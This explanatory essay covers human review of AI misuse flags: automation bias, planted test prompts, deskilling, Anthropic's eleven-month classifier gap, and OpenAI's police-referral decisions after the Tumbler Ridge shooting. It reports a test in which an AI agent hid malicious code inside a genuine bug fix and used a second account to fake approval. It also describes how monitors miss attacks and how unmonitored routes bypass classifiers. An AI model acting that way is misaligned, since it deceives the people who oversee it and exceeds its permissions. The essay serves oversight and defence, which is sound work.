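No AI company seems to have published an experiment on the staff who review its misuse flags. The existing research is about people who do partly similar work.

Like misuse reviewers, users who approve an agent's actions see mostly harmless requests. But they want the agent to finish the job, which gives them a reason to click "yes" that misuse reviewers lack. Radiologists are trained experts who look for something rare and serious, but their patients are not trying to deceive them.

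Content moderators are a closer comparison to misuse reviewers, since they apply written rules to other people's words. *Power Echoes* (2026), a study of how moderators judge disputes between people of unequal power, cites earlier research in which moderators relied too much on an algorithm's suggestions. It also notes that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and that moderators can focus too much on some kinds of content and overlook others. But moderators usually judge something already public, such as an abusive comment, while misuse reviewers have to judge what a user might do with an answer.

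*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experiment that would work well for testing misuse reviewers. Participants reported illegal posts, some with AI help and some without. Those with help received correct advice on one illegal post and deliberately wrong advice on another. In one version, the AI cited a plausible but incorrect section of the law. The participants were not trained staff, but a provider could test its own reviewers the same way by attaching a wrong verdict to a few cases whose answers it knows. The difference in reviewers' accuracy between cases with correct verdicts and cases with wrong ones would show how much they depend on the classifier.

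### Planting test cases

To keep rare threats in screeners' minds, airport security software projects a fake gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener finds out immediately afterwards that it was a test. Many countries require this, mainly for training and for monitoring individual screeners.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In the study, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary images, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 images with feedback helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary images, whether the added images were scattered among the ordinary ones or grouped in the middle. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. In the scattered version, every added image had a T, so the share of all images with a T rose from 10%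 to 25%.

The benefit did not carry over well from one target to another. When students looked for both T and O, they improved more on the letter the researchers planted more often. Further experiments suggested that planting works by making targets seem more common, rather than by giving feedback. Test cases about scams would therefore probably do little to help reviewers notice a weapons project. A provider would need realistic test cases for every kind of misuse it worries about, and it may have few real examples of the worst kinds to copy.

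Planting enough test cases to change reviewers' expectations also takes time. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 flags are real. To raise the share of real or realistic cases to 10%, the provider would have to add 100 test cases, for a total of 110 in 1,100. At five minutes each, the test cases would take reviewers more than eight hours.

The other evidence is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases improved sensitivity no more than a second reader did in simulated screening. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection. The bursts also increased false alarms in that experiment, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

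Test cases are still useful for measurement, even if they don't improve reviewers' attention. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted cases, the estimated recall is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known failures among the actions that people approve, and capping each reviewer's workload. It also suggests tracking how long people spend on each case and how often they overrule the system. This advice is about AI agents and doesn't come from a trial, but a reviewer who suddenly starts closing cases in ten seconds is a warning sign in any queue.

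Feedback on ordinary cases can backfire. Caruso and colleagues found that people's thresholds shifted more when they learned after every item whether they were right. If 99% of flags are false, reviewers mostly learn that they were right to dismiss a case. Planted cases avoid this because reviewers get feedback on targets rather than on harmless cases.

Researchers have reduced the low-prevalence effect by falsely telling people that they had missed targets. A company could hardly do that to its staff for long. Caruso and colleagues also describe an experiment with breast X-rays in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too quick to see cancer.

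### Changing what reviewers see, and when

Another way to reduce automation bias is to hide the classifier's verdict until the reviewer has made a judgement. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* tested people who interpreted X-rays alone and then saw an AI's opinion. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). Wrong advice therefore still misled some people who had judged first. The study compared the same people before and after the advice, so it can't show whether seeing the advice first would have been worse.

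On those figures, the advice raises average accuracy as long as it is right more than about 26% of the time, or 42% for students:

4.8 ÷ (13.4 + 4.8) ≈ 26%

9.6 ÷ (13.0 + 9.6) ≈ 42%

A flag from a monitor with 15% precision would fail both tests as a verdict, so reviewers would do better to treat it only as a reason to open the case.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average, though many designers hope they will help people decide when to trust a machine. Showing the evidence itself may work better, because reviewers can read it and disagree with the machine. Highlighting suspicious words seemed to help raters in the small Google pilot described earlier.

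Summaries are riskier because the reviewer may never read the original. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Google DeepMind's warning that attackers could aim harmless-looking summaries at human reviewers to exploit their automation bias. Someone who knows a model summarises flagged conversations could similarly try to write messages the model will describe as innocent.

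### Breaks and second readers

In Mackworth's experiment, a half-hour break after the first half hour fully restored performance. A provider that copied this schedule would lose half of its reviewing time, but shorter breaks may be enough. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline and took up less than a tenth of the working time. Warning people to be especially alert did not help in Mackworth's test. Breaks should help most when attention drifts, but a well-rested reviewer who has seen 500 false alarms still has good reason to expect the next flag to be false.

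A second reader could catch some of what the first one misses. Suppose each has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, and the provider acts if either calls a case harmful. If their mistakes are unrelated, recall rises to 96% and the false positive rate to almost 10%. If the second reader always agrees with the first, recall stays at 80% and the provider pays for two reviews. Becker and colleagues note that experiments on rare targets have produced conflicting results on whether two readers reduce the problem. Both readers may have raised their thresholds for the same reason.

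The second reader could also be a machine. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* covers 95 breast cancers. In 15 of them, at least one human first reader missed the cancer, and the AI missed eight. Several people read each image, so these counts do not show that the AI was more accurate than a typical reader. Seven of the AI's eight misses were plain masses, while more than half of the cancers people missed had other features, such as distorted tissue. If people and classifiers also miss different kinds of misuse, a provider could have a person and a classifier judge a case and send it to a third judge if they disagree. The first two would have to decide without seeing each other's answers.

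### Protecting reviewers from what they read

Some reviewers read threats, hate speech and descriptions of abuse every day. Besides harming them, this could affect their decisions. A distressed reviewer might skim the worst passages, and one who is used to violent language might no longer notice when it turns into a plan. These effects are plausible, but there is much less evidence about them than about rare targets or automation bias.

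*HateBuffer* (2025) rewords hate speech before moderators read it, to protect them. In misuse review, a milder paraphrase of a threat could remove the detail that shows it is serious, such as a time or the name of a building. Reviewers would need access to the original, at least before dismissing a case or suspending an account.

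## Whether people can still tell when the monitoring is wrong

Tiredness and automation bias can mislead even a skilled reviewer. Over time, reviewers may also lose skill because a machine now does most of the job. Psychologists call this deskilling.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a process because they consider people slow and unreliable. They automate the parts they can and leave the operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. This remaining work is often harder than the original job, since machines tend to fail in unusual conditions and the operators have less practice.

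Bainbridge argued that lack of practice affects thinking as well as manual skill. People recall knowledge less easily when they rarely use it, and they learn which remedies work by trying them and seeing the results. The first people to supervise an automated plant could draw on years of running it by hand, but their successors would not have that experience.

This argument applies only partly to misuse review. Suppose a provider's first reviewers read hundreds of randomly chosen conversations a week, and so learned how chemistry students and crime novelists usually ask about poison. Then the provider installs a cascade, and new reviewers see only conversations that two classifiers have flagged. Unlike a plant operator with nothing to do, these reviewers get plenty of practice at deciding flagged cases, so that skill should survive. But they never practice noticing misuse in unflagged conversations,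 the skill they would need to find what the monitor missed.

Bainbridge recommended regular periods of manual work and practice on simulators, but noted that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. She also pointed out that engineers add alarms because people cannot watch a machine attentively for hours, but someone then has to notice when an alarm stops working.

### Polish doctors before and after AI

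The best-known recent evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. After that, doctors had the software's help or worked without it depending on the date of the examination.

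The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

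The study was observational, however, and had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so it cannot rule out that something else changed at the same time. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including 734 with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. That difference could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if the patients or the working conditions had also changed.

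Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill that took thousands of examinations to learn. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to highlight something, a habit they could perhaps drop fairly quickly. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. The study is a good reason to check reviewers for deskilling, but the six-point drop is a poor guide to how large the effect on them would be.

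No comparable before-and-after study of misuse reviewers seems to exist, but a provider could run one. Reviewers would judge cases with known answers, without seeing a classifier's score, before the provider introduced a new monitor and again some months later. Each round would need about 770 harmful cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 80% to 74%. If twenty reviewers split those cases and spent five minutes on each, they would each work a little over three hours per round.

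### When reviewers lack the expertise

Some reviewers never had the necessary skill. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a request for Claude's help with writing a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which genetically alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The research aimed to change how well the chikungunya virus spreads and evades the immune system. Mosquitoes carry the virus, which causes fever and severe pain.

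A reviewer with no training in virology would see a funding application in ordinary academic language. The phrase "gain-of-function" might alarm them, but legitimate laboratories do such research too. The reviewer would have to judge whether the proposed mutations were likely to work and whether the stated purpose required them.

Code can be just as difficult to judge. In a UK AI Security Institute test described on ai.rud.is, an AI agent hid a malicious program inside a genuine bug fix, submitted it to someone else's software project, and used a second account to make the change look approved. The agent acted on its own initiative, but a person could ask a model for the same kind of code. A reviewer who checked only that the code fixed the bug would have cleared it.

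In signal detection theory, a reviewer who cannot tell harmful cases from harmless ones has a d′ of 0, meaning that their recall and false positive rate are equal at every threshold. In the earlier example, two classifiers left about 590 flags, of which 90 were real. If such a reviewer upheld half of the flags, about 295 would remain, of which 45 would be real. Precision would still be 15%, and half of the flagged misuse would be dismissed. If the reviewer upheld every flag, the company could truthfully say that a person had reviewed every case, but the results would be the same as without the review.

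A model could explain the virology to a reviewer who isn't a specialist, but the reviewer couldn't check the explanation. A provider could instead hire a few specialists and have two of them judge the same cases separately. If they often disagreed, many of the cases would have no reliable answer, and a monitor's measured accuracy on them would mean little.

### Eleven months without classifiers

Even an expert can judge only the cases that reach the review queue. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had been off for eleven months on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. During that time, the queue received no flags from those platforms. The Next Web reports that the vast majority of the roughly 50,000 contractors could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

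When a classifier gives a high score to ordinary traffic, the system stops the reply and saves a record that staff can review later. Traffic from the contractor platforms carried a setting meant only for Anthropic's internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the record-keeping.

There are good reasons to switch off blocking for some internal work. Researchers measuring how much a model knows about pathogens, for example, need to see its answers. Switching off record-keeping is much harder to justify, because keeping records would not have interrupted anyone. Separate settings would also have made it less likely that both were off by mistake. If blocking and record-keeping each have a 1% chance of being off by mistake on a given route, and the mistakes are independent, both will be off on one route in 10,000. If a single setting with the same 1% chance controls both, they will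 both be off on one route in 100.

In May 2025, the month the gap began, Anthropic said its staff manually vetted users before giving them access without the classifiers. They checked whether the user's organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how it protected information. But outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic now says many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for. According to a footnote that The Next Web describes, an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red teamer.

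### Why nobody noticed

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had left the platforms out, so staff had little reason to check them.

The missing records probably hid the problem too, because a route with no monitor looks the same on a chart of flags as a route with no misuse. Customers complain when a classifier blocks them by mistake, but the contractors were unlikely to complain about getting through. Their job as red teamers was to extract forbidden answers, so they would probably have counted each one as a success.

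But a working classifier also produces false alarms, and their absence could have served as a warning. The contractors' 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,500 flags, or roughly 200 a day, at the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic measured on ordinary traffic in its later system. The true number is uncertain because the classifiers and traffic were different, and red teaming would have added many more flags. Still, a route that normally produces anything like 200 flags a day should almost never have a day with none. An automatic alert for such days would take little work, but it would have to count each route separately, since 200 missing flags could easily go unnoticed in the total for all of Anthropic's traffic.

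Other safeguards at Anthropic have failed without anyone noticing at the time. thezvi points to an evaluation in which a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times. The company discovered this only in a later review. He also quotes the company's admission that misconfigured filters had let unwanted transcripts into training data for several generations of models. Both cases make it more plausible that other monitors could be wrong without anyone knowing, although neither involved misuse by customers.

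### What the later scan could find

Claude Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk in its later scan, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 62, although Anthropic mentions a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

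The scan is good evidence against crude misuse, because Sonnet 5 would very probably have marked the transcript if a contractor had plainly asked how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The scan is weaker evidence against misuse by someone who took care to hide their intent.

The scan covered only what people typed, so it could miss a harmful answer to a disguised question. Short conversations also do not rule out a long project. The contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, and one of them could have spread a project over many short conversations across several months. A scan of individual transcripts would catch that person only if at least one transcript looked dangerous by itself.

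The exclusion of deliberate testing is the hardest to defend, because Anthropic says a red-teaming job would have been a way in. Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Reading all of them might not have settled the matter, because an honest red teamer and a malicious one would type much the same questions and differ in what they did with the answers.

### Why the risk estimate went up

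In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August the company retroactively changed that rating to low.

Anthropic's search found no harm, but the company still raised its estimate of risk because the discovery of the gap suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This reasoning is sound. A company that believed it had covered every important route, and then found one that had been open for eleven months, should have less confidence in its coverage elsewhere.

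Red teaming through a bug bounty tests the classifiers only on routes where they run, so even a perfect result would provide no evidence about the other routes. thezvi writes that if someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had used a route where the classifiers don't run instead of finding a jailbreak.

The stolen API key on the same platforms also gave contractors about two weeks' access to Mythos Preview without biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of receiving the outside tip, but its staff did not know where to look until then.

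### Planting prompts on every route

A provider can plant test cases in its traffic as well as in its reviewers' queues. Someone sends a prompt that the monitor should catch, then checks whether the system stopped the reply, saved a record and sent it to a reviewer. This test would have revealed the problem on the contractor platforms on the first day.

People can tell that a monitor is switched off by sending it a few prompts it should flag. One miss could be bad luck, but if a working monitor catches 95% of these prompts and its misses are independent, it would miss three in a row only once in 8,000 attempts.

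Test prompts must be processed in the same way as real ones. If employees send them from accounts with an internal-use setting that turns off the classifiers, the test won't show whether the classifiers work on other accounts. Testing with a real question about nerve agents also risks getting a real answer. Antivirus companies avoid a similar problem by using a harmless file that they have agreed to treat as a virus. A provider could likewise train its classifiers to flag a nonsense phrase. This would confirm that the classifiers were running and connected to the review system, but not that they could recognise a question about nerve agents.

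Planted prompts also cannot test routes that nobody has put on the list. To find those routes, a provider could compare the number of exchanges its model servers handled with the number its classifiers scored. The contractor platforms produced about 400,000 exchanges a day, so if the servers recorded those exchanges and the classifiers did not score them, the difference would have been hard to miss.

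### The rule of three

It takes many more tests to show that a working monitor rarely makes mistakes. Suppose the monitor misses a share m of harmful prompts, and a tester sends n of them. If the results are independent, the probability of seeing no misses is

P(no misses) = (1 − m)ⁿ

To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this probability to 5% and solve for m:

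m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a monitor catches all 300 planted prompts, its miss rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a monitor with a miss rate of 1% or more would miss at least one of the 300 at least 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. When there are no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3 divided by the number of prompts, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A single miss in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. To show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 prompts and no misses.

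The 1% applies only to prompts like those in the test. If all 300 use known jailbreaks, the result is weak evidence about new ones. The same is true of languages and subjects that the test leaves out. Testers cannot include an attack they haven't imagined, which is the same difficulty Bainbridge described with simulators.

Spreading the tests across routes also makes them less informative about each route. If a provider sends 30 prompts down each of ten routes and sees no misses, it can infer that the average miss rate is below about 1%, but for any single route the limit is about 10%. Choosing routes at random in proportion to traffic is worse, because the test may miss a small route entirely. If the contractor platforms carried 0.5% of all traffic, a test of 300 prompts would have about a 22% chance of never reaching them.

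By the same rule, finding no malicious intent in the 30 red-teaming transcripts would exclude only a rate above about 10%, or some 38 of the 378, even if staff could recognise such intent perfectly.

### Looking for real misuse that the monitor missed

Testers write the planted prompts, which may differ from real misuse, so a provider also needs to know how the monitor handles real cases. Random samples of unflagged exchanges reveal little when misuse is rare. If reviewers found nothing harmful in a sample of 10,000, there could still be up to 30,000 harmful exchanges in 100 million, at 95% confidence by the rule of three.

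Reviewers will find more harmful exchanges the monitor missed if they look where misses are likely, such as in exchanges that scored just below the threshold and in the history of accounts the provider has already banned. If investigators find 40 harmful exchanges in those accounts and the monitor had flagged 10 of them, its recall on that set was 25%. Its recall on all misuse is probably lower, because investigators are less likely to notice an account that the monitor never flagged. Cases that began with an outside tip give a fairer estimate because the monitor played no part in finding them.

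Testers should also measure each stage separately. Anthropic runs a two-stage monitor on its own employees' use of its models, mainly to catch misconduct by the models. According to thezvi, the first stage did mostly very well in tests. The second cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also discarded most of the true alarms. If the first stage of a monitor catches 90% of real cases and the second keeps 40% of those, the whole system catches only 36%. Testing only the first stage would miss this drop.

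That monitor also checks only 0.2% of one category of traffic, according to ai.rud.is, and the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating for misaligned models all happened in that category. If someone sends 100 harmful requests through a route sampled at that rate, the monitor has only about an 18% chance of examining any of them.

### Letting outsiders check

Employees tend to test for the failures they already have in mind. In February and March 2026, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitor and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic said none was as severe as those it already knew about, which means it already knew of worse ones.

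Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) carried out a different kind of check for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future, following Anthropic's announcement about independent evaluators.

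A review of that kind would probably not have caught the classifier gap, because it concerned misaligned models rather than weapons. More importantly, readers could not have learned from the February report that the contractor platforms had no classifiers, because Anthropic didn't know either. To find such a gap, auditors would need to see the server records and send their own test prompts. They would also need to be free to publish what they found.

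Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in overseeing the company, has been able to request an external review of the risk reports since April 2026. Anthropic's policy also lets the Trust approve the reviewer. When the August report came out, the Trust had not requested a review of it.

### When one model labels, screens and reviews

A provider may use versions of one language model to label a classifier's training examples, serve as the classifier, review its flags and grade the test of the whole system. Anthropic, for instance, builds its misuse classifiers from Claude models, and it used a Claude model to scan the contractors' messages. Using related models makes shared mistakes more likely, though it doesn't prove that these models made the same ones.

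Suppose a test contains 100 harmful prompts, but the model that labels them marks only 80 as harmful because the other 20 use a technique that it wrongly labels harmless. The classifier, which learned from the same model's labels, catches 76 of the 80 and none of the 20. Its measured recall is 76 ÷ 80 = 95%, but its true recall is 76%. If the same model then reviews the exchanges that the classifier passed, it will clear the 20 again, and a manager will see agreement at every stage.

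In the BELLS-O tests of misuse detectors, a Mistral model scored three points higher on prompts that another Mistral model had helped write, which is a small hint of such an effect. Those prompts were plain requests, and shared mistakes could matter more on difficult ones.

They can also distort attempts to estimate how much misuse a provider has missed. One method, which ecologists use to count animals, compares two independent searches:

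estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

Suppose there are 200 harmful exchanges, 100 obvious and 100 subtle. Two monitors each catch 90 of the obvious ones, 81 of them in common, and neither catches any of the subtle ones. The formula gives an estimated total of 90 × 90 ÷ 81 = 100 harmful exchanges. The provider would conclude that each monitor has a recall of 90%, when it is actually 45%. The estimate would be right if the monitors' mistakes were independent, but both monitors miss all the subtle exchanges.

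A related model can still find real faults, especially if it has information that the people it is checking left out. Anthropic's August report includes a 24-minute review of its misalignment section by Claude Mythos 5, which had access to internal messages, documents and code. The model criticised one part as more reassuring than the full record supported, and noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. But this shows only that the model could check a document against existing records, and the system never saved flags that were needed to check the February report.

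The written reasoning of some newer models has also become harder to monitor. OpenAI reports this for GPT-6 Astra, for example. People who read a reviewing model's reasoning may therefore not learn why it cleared a case.

A provider could use another developer's model for the second check. This should help, but models that learned from similar data, or from each other's output, may make the same mistakes. The more reliable test is to have qualified people label a few hundred cases, including some that every model called harmless, before they see any model's verdict. In the example with 100 harmful prompts, people who understood the technique would find the 20 that the model had mislabelled. For biology and exploit code, the provider would need some of the few specialists who can do this, and would have to give them enough labelling work to keep them in practice.

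## Decisions kept for people: police reports, appeals and what the law requires

A provider can reverse a mistaken account suspension but not a report to the police. At OpenAI, people decide whether to make such a report. Their judgement came under public scrutiny after Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had banned eight months earlier, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

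### The account OpenAI banned

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister about two weeks after the attack. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the case because it had not found "credible and imminent planning". When the attacker's name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second account, despite a system meant to catch banned users who return.

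The letter does not mention any disagreement among staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting on it. Over several days, Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it. OpenAI has said it considered a referral, but the details of who argued for what come from the Journal's reporting.

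According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), the employees who reviewed the account saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others". A company spokeswoman gave the threshold for a referral as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". If both quotations are accurate, staff and managers judged the same conversations by almost the same wording and reached opposite conclusions.

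The Next Web argues that detection worked and that the failure came afterwards. That seems right about June 2025. The monitor flagged the account and people read the messages, so a faster classifier or a shorter queue would probably have made no difference.

But the second account was a failure of detection. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the court ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI also says she complained about updates it made in autumn 2025, which suggests that she was still using ChatGPT months after the ban. OpenAI cites the refusals to defend the model's behaviour, but if many of them came from the second account, they were also warnings that the company missed.

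### How the threshold changed

OpenAI has described its test for telling the police in slightly different words over time.

| Date | When OpenAI would tell the police |
| --- | --- |
| June 2025, as the spokeswoman later described it | A "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" |
| August 2025 | Reviewers find an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", in which case OpenAI "may" refer it |
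| February 2026 | An "imminent and credible risk", even if the user has not discussed a target, means and timing |
| April 2026 | The same flexible test, but OpenAI now says "we notify" the police |

The words "imminent" and "credible" remain after the change, which mainly affects the evidence that reviewers need. In June 2025 they looked for planning and did not find it, but they can now infer a risk of violence from a conversation that contains no complete plan. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

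O'Leary states that OpenAI would refer Van Rootselaar's June 2025 account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today. This is an important admission, but the company made it knowing what she went on to do. A fairer test would mix her old conversations with those of other banned users and give them to reviewers who did not know the outcome. It should also count how many of the other users the reviewers would refer, because a rule that picks out five similar accounts along with hers is very different from one that picks out five thousand.

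The letter dates the work on the new criteria to "several months" earlier, which probably puts it before the attack. If so, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned for violence. It evidently either did not recheck this account or rechecked it without making a referral. Rechecking old bans whenever the criteria change would be a fairly easy safeguard, since the provider has already found the accounts.

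### Lawsuits, inquiries and a Canadian bill

In March 2026, the family of a badly injured 12-year-old sued OpenAI in British Columbia, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the attacker plan. Seven families sued in California in April. By September there were 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The province then filed its own suit in California (Mall, 2026, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*).

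Proctor (2026), in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, reports that OpenAI first argued that any legal action belongs in British Columbia. On 7 December, the company also argued that it had no legal duty to alert the police. According to Bot Mutiny, it told the court that it does not have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. It has made a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

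The comparison with therapists comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 decision in which California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI can point out that it has no professional relationship with its users and has far more users than any therapist has patients. The families can reply that OpenAI chose to look for violent users, found this one, and had trained staff assess her. That makes it better informed than a company that only stores messages.

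A few days before the December motion, a federal judge refused to seal the attacker's conversations in full and allowed only narrow redactions. Outsiders may therefore be able to assess what the reviewers saw.

Canadian officials are looking into the case separately. British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest, and Canada's AI safety institute has obtained OpenAI's protocols and is preparing a report, according to press reports collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1375*.

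When The Next Web wrote about the case in April, no Canadian law required AI companies to report threats. In June the federal government introduced Bill C-34, which would impose a duty on chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and require protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) quotes Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of a Canadian AI safety group, as saying the bill's effect depends on the details. A crisis protocol could mean calling the police or showing the user a helpline number. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted.

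### What happened after later referrals

OpenAI's 200 or more referrals in the third quarter of 2026 average a little over two a day, or about one for every six million weekly users. Rijo notes that the company has not said how many led to arrests or involved threats against specific people. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 covering the second half of 2026, but has not committed to including referral counts by country.

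OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

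The evidence is stronger in a Florida case that IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) describes, citing USA Today. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Local police then spoke to the woman and could verify his conduct independently, because she had kept screenshots of his threats and harassment. He pleaded guilty to three felony charges and received eight years' probation, without a formal conviction.

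In the Florida case, too, police received the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, which can contain important context. The replies might make it obvious if ChatGPT had agreed to play a character in a thriller, and they would show if it had encouraged a real plan. OpenAI's reviewers may therefore have a fuller picture than the officers who decide whether to make an arrest.

Anthropic also reports some users. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two referrals within six weeks, one over an alleged threat to the company's chief executive. Brinsa criticises Anthropic for not publishing a threshold for either referral.

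Reporting is much more routine where the law defines what to report. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. Staff can often tell that an image is illegal just by looking at it, but a violent message rarely proves what its writer will do.

### The case for reporting more

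British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said soon after the attack that OpenAI had had the opportunity to prevent it (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The families suing the company take a similar view, and so did some OpenAI staff, if the Journal's account is right. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since apologised for not alerting the police.

Their best argument is that the police can find out things a provider cannot. A conversation about guns may look ambiguous to a reviewer in California but alarming to a local officer who knows about earlier calls to the house or can check whether the family owns guns. On this view, a reviewer does not need to be confident that a user will attack someone, because the police can investigate before deciding what to do.

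A ban without a referral can also leave nobody watching the user. If the ban works, the provider can no longer see what the user does, and no one else learns that there was a reason to worry. According to a court filing cited in The Canadian Press' *A timeline before and after mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (2026), Van Rootselaar and an alleged co-conspirator exchanged almost 74,000 texts from 1 August 2025 to the day of the attack, all after the June ban. OpenAI had no access to those texts, but police with a reason to investigate might have obtained them.

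The same dates offer some support for OpenAI's original decision. If the plan took shape only in August, there may have been no imminent threat to find in June. That would also be a reason to drop the imminence requirement, since a reviewer sees only what a user has typed so far.

A report might not have prevented the attack. In the events behind *Tarasoff*, the therapist alerted the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go. He later killed Tatiana Tarasoff. Nobody can know whether Canadian police would have done more with a tip about ChatGPT messages.

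### The case for reporting less

Looser criteria for referring users to the police lead to more referrals of people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose 5,000 users a quarter write something violent enough to worry a reviewer, and ten of them will go on to attack someone. A strict rule leads to 200 referrals, including four of the ten attackers. A looser rule leads to 2,000, including eight. With the looser rule, police receive the names of four more attackers and 1,796 more people who were no danger, or 449 for each extra attacker. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic because attackers are so rare.

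Whether that is a good trade depends on what the police do next. A short conversation at the door might be a reasonable burden to impose on someone to prevent a school shooting. Two months in custody is a much heavier one, and sending armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis can put that person in danger. A wrongly banned user can appeal to OpenAI, but the appeal cannot end a police investigation.

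Human review also raises a privacy objection, even when reviewers take no action. If 15% of flags are correct, as in the earlier two-stage example, most conversations reviewers open belong to people who did nothing wrong. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user data and requires them to work in secure systems, but users may find it hard to tell who reads their messages and why. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that people also read ChatGPT conversations, some with sensitive personal details, to improve OpenAI's models. This work is separate from misuse review, but users worried about privacy have little reason to care about the distinction.

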